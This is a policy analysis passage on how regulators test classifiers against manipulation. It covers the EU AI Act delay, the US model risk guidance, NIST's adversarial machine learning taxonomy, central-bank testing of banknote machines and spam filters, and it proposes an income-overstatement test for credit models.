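Article 15 was due to apply to credit models from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the aim was to have standards and guidelines ready first (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The EU adopted the delay on 29 June 2026 (Pala, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, 2026) and published the final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 (AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). As of December 2026, lenders have about a year left to prepare.

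Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Authorities will presume that a provider that follows one of these harmonised standards meets the corresponding duty. The standards may therefore matter more in practice than the wording of Article 15. They could require every credit model to withstand a specified attack, or only require providers to keep certain documents.

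The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's banking supervisors, hasn't filled the gap. In November 2025 it found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and banking law, and saw no immediate need for new guidelines (Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*). In 2026 and 2027 it plans to promote a common approach among supervisors, which could prevent those in different countries from interpreting "appropriate" differently.

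Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* describes how the EBA matched the Act's duties to existing ones. For example, banks that use high-risk systems must report incidents under the Act, and already have to report major computer incidents under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. But applicants who manipulate a bank's credit model by overstating their incomes don't break into its computers, so the bank may see no computer incident to report even if the model has approved hundreds of these applicants.

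### The US guidance leaves out manipulation

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and non-generative AI, which includes credit models built from decision trees. It excludes generative AI, so a language model that reads applicants' payslips would not be covered.

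The supervisors don't mention deliberate manipulation in the guidance. They say they won't criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, though they may still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

Some of the supervisors' general advice could still expose manipulation. They recommend comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes, though for loans this may take a year and a half. They also suggest testing a model on data from outside the training sample and on data from a different period, but neither test shows how people will respond to a new rule.

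The guidance's most useful advice is probably to have "effective challenge", a critical review by independent experts with enough standing to get the model changed. Such an expert could ask how many decisions would change if applicants overstated their incomes by a fifth. However, the guidance contains nothing to prompt that question, and a bank could complete the review without anyone asking it.

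The supervisors withdrew several older documents at the same time. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists among them a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, where people also try to avoid detection.

### NIST's view of the available defences

A bank that wants official advice on attacks can turn to NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which is also voluntary. It concludes that designing a model that resists evasion and stays accurate remains an open problem. It contrasts machine learning with cryptography, where mathematicians can prove some methods secure under stated conditions. The widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs, and developers adopt most defences because they seem to work.

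The defences that have held up best are adversarial training and formal verification, which earlier sections described, and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to each of many copies of an input and uses the model's most common answer. For some inputs, this guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. All three defences reduce accuracy or need a lot of computing, and a guarantee against small changes may not cover an applicant who overstates their income by a fifth.

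Many other defences failed soon after publication because their developers tested them only against weak attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it, and should measure its accuracy and resistance together. They add that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers often can't be compared.

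Lawmakers can't require a proven defence if none exists, which supports the open wording of Article 15. Without one, a provider's documents are also limited as evidence, because a lender can truthfully record that it used adversarial training and still have a model that fails against the next attack. Vassilev and colleagues advise organisations that rely on models for important decisions to consider measures beyond adversarial testing. For a lender, that could mean verifying incomes.

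### What a euro machine has to pass

The *Decision of the European Central Bank of 16 September 2010* allows banks to use a customer-operated banknote machine only if a national central bank has tested its type and the ECB has listed it. The same applies to staff-operated machines that banks use to check notes before reissuing them. Banks must keep the tested factory settings unless the national central bank agrees to stricter ones, so a bank can't loosen a machine's limits even if the machine rejects too many worn notes.

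The test deck contains genuine notes, counterfeits from circulation, and imitations that the central banks make themselves. These imitations copy only certain properties of a euro note, much like the forgeries that fooled the Moscow machines. The central bank feeds notes into the machine in every orientation that the machine supports. The ECB sets these limits for a deposit machine that can trace notes to an account:

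| Result | Limit |
|---|---|
| Counterfeits or imitations accepted as genuine | None |
| Counterfeits classed as suspect or doubtful, so that the machine keeps them | At least 90% |
| Genuine notes not recognised as genuine | At most 1% |
| Genuine notes classed as fit to reissue | At least 90% |

The test therefore limits both kinds of error. A machine that rejected every piece of paper would catch all the counterfeits and still fail.

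Central banks repeat the test every year and after any update that affects a machine's main functions. Under the ECB's *Decision of the European Central Bank of 7 September 2012* (2012), a pass is valid for one year from the end of the month of the test. If a listed type of machine can no longer detect every counterfeit known to the euro area's central banks, the ECB must remove it from the list without waiting for the next annual test.

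Central banks can also inspect a bank's machines without warning and take samples of the notes it has processed. If they find a breach, they set a deadline for correcting it and can forbid the bank to reissue the affected denomination until then. When a dangerous new counterfeit appears, they can order banks to temporarily stop reissuing a denomination. In 2013, banks in Moscow announced a similar step themselves.

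The ECB's list includes some machines that no central bank has tested but whose manufacturers guarantee in writing that they have the same hardware and software as a tested type. The central banks accept no liability if a tested machine later fails. These rules do not cover the counterfeit detectors that shops use, although manufacturers can choose to have them tested, as the ECB's *Testing of banknote authentication devices* explains.

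The 1% limit for genuine notes also allows many false alarms. A machine at that limit could reject 10,000 of a million genuine notes, which might come with only 14 forgeries. *Decision (EU) 2025/2182 of the European Central Bank of 16 October 2025* (2025) acknowledges that, in some countries, a high percentage of suspected counterfeits often prove to be genuine. It lets national central banks extend the second-machine check, already allowed for doubtful notes, to suspected counterfeits. Even if the second machine accepts a suspected counterfeit, the bank must send it to the central bank instead of giving it to another customer.

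### How the Bank of England tests machines

The Bank of England's *Framework for the Testing of Automatic Banknote Handling Machines* (2022) also requires a test at least once a year and doesn't allow a machine to accept a single counterfeit. The test pack includes at least five notes of each of the counterfeit types that together made up 90% of the previous year's finds. The Bank adds artificial counterfeits designed to simulate future threats, so a machine has to detect more than the forgeries already in circulation.

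Suppose a machine accepts 20% of notes of one forged design, and the Bank feeds in five of them in four orientations each. If the errors are independent, the machine's chance of rejecting the notes all 20 times, and so passing, is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A machine that accepts only 1% of such notes would pass 82% of the time. The test is therefore good at finding weaknesses large enough for a forger to exploit, as long as the pack contains the design that the machine wrongly accepts.

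Unlike the ECB, the Bank sets no minimum acceptance rate for genuine notes and tells businesses to check for themselves how well a machine accepts them. A machine that often rejects genuine notes could therefore pass, though its manufacturer might struggle to sell it.

Since 2021, manufacturers have also been able to run the test on their own premises with counterfeits that the Bank of England supplies (Bank of England, *Testing automatic banknote handling machines*). The Bank can then require the manufacturer to deliver, within six weeks, a machine for checking. Testing this way saves effort, but the manufacturer reports the result and has the most to gain from a pass.

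The Bank's strictest standard also requires a minimum set of sensors, which addresses a weakness that better software can't correct. It has applied to new models since January 2024 and will extend to all machines in January 2029.

If a machine fails, the Bank can remove it from its published list until it passes a new test. The manufacturer must then give the corrected software a new version number, so that owners can check whether their machine has it. The consequences are milder than in the euro area. Professional Security's *ATM cash integrity standard* describes the framework as voluntary. The pressure to use listed machines comes from an industry code, which, according to UK Finance (2023), requires a business that refills a cash machine with its customers' notes to check them on a listed machine.

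### Few duties for spam filters

Annex III of the AI Act does not list spam filters. The European Commission uses them as an example of minimal-risk AI, for which the Act contains no special safety requirements. A mail provider with an AI filter must still support its staff's understanding of AI. According to Data Protection Report, this duty applies to everyone who provides or uses AI systems at work.

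Other laws concern the provider's security more than the filter's accuracy. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires appropriate security for personal data, and the NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires communications services to manage risks to their systems. Neither specifies how much phishing a filter must catch or how much wanted mail it may hide. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 mainly regulates senders, who must not disguise where a message comes from and must let recipients opt out. It leaves providers free to decide what to block.

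There is a good case for regulating spam filters lightly. Spammers change their methods so fast that even a set of test messages renewed every two months would soon be out of date. Providers can correct their filters within hours, and users can see the spam that gets through and move to another service.

The case is weaker for false rejections, because users often don't know that a message is missing. Independent researchers can find some faults without official access. Vassilev and colleagues mention a team that trained an imitation of a filter from the email security company Proofpoint and used what it learned to get past the real one. But outside researchers can't measure how much legitimate mail a provider hides from all its users. Requiring providers to publish that figure would probably help users more than an official spam test.

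### Could credit models sit an exam too?

The banknote test is strong because manufacturers can't choose an easier one, whereas lenders can choose how to test their own classifiers. FraudBench's attack on loan records succeeded either 3.7 times or 2,832 times, depending on how the researchers handled invalid records, and a lender could truthfully document the lower figure.

But central banks have advantages that a banking supervisor lacks. They issue the genuine notes, the law requires banks to send them suspicious notes, and they can test every machine with the same forgery. Lenders' credit models use different features, so a false application written for one lender may lack many of the fields that another requires. Lenders often can't tell which defaulters lied, so a supervisor would struggle to collect real examples. And if the supervisor reused its false applications every year, developers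 could train their models to reject those and few other false applications.

Documentation also lets a lender show protections that are outside the model. Suppose two lenders use the same model, but only one verifies every applicant's income. A test of the model alone would give both lenders the same result, even though applicants can fool only the other lender with a false figure. But documentation can record a lot of effort without showing how many manipulated applications still get through.

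A supervisor could avoid some of these problems by prescribing a procedure instead of a fixed set of applications. Each lender would take past defaulters whom its current model would refuse, raise their stated incomes by 20%, and recalculate any fields that depend on income. It would count how many the model approved and how many of those its income checks caught. If the model approved 300 of 1,000 and the checks caught 270, the lender would report that 30 got through, along with the share of good borrowers it had turned away. The supervisor would have to change the alterations regularly, as central banks do with their test counterfeits, or lenders would prepare only for incomes overstated by 20%.
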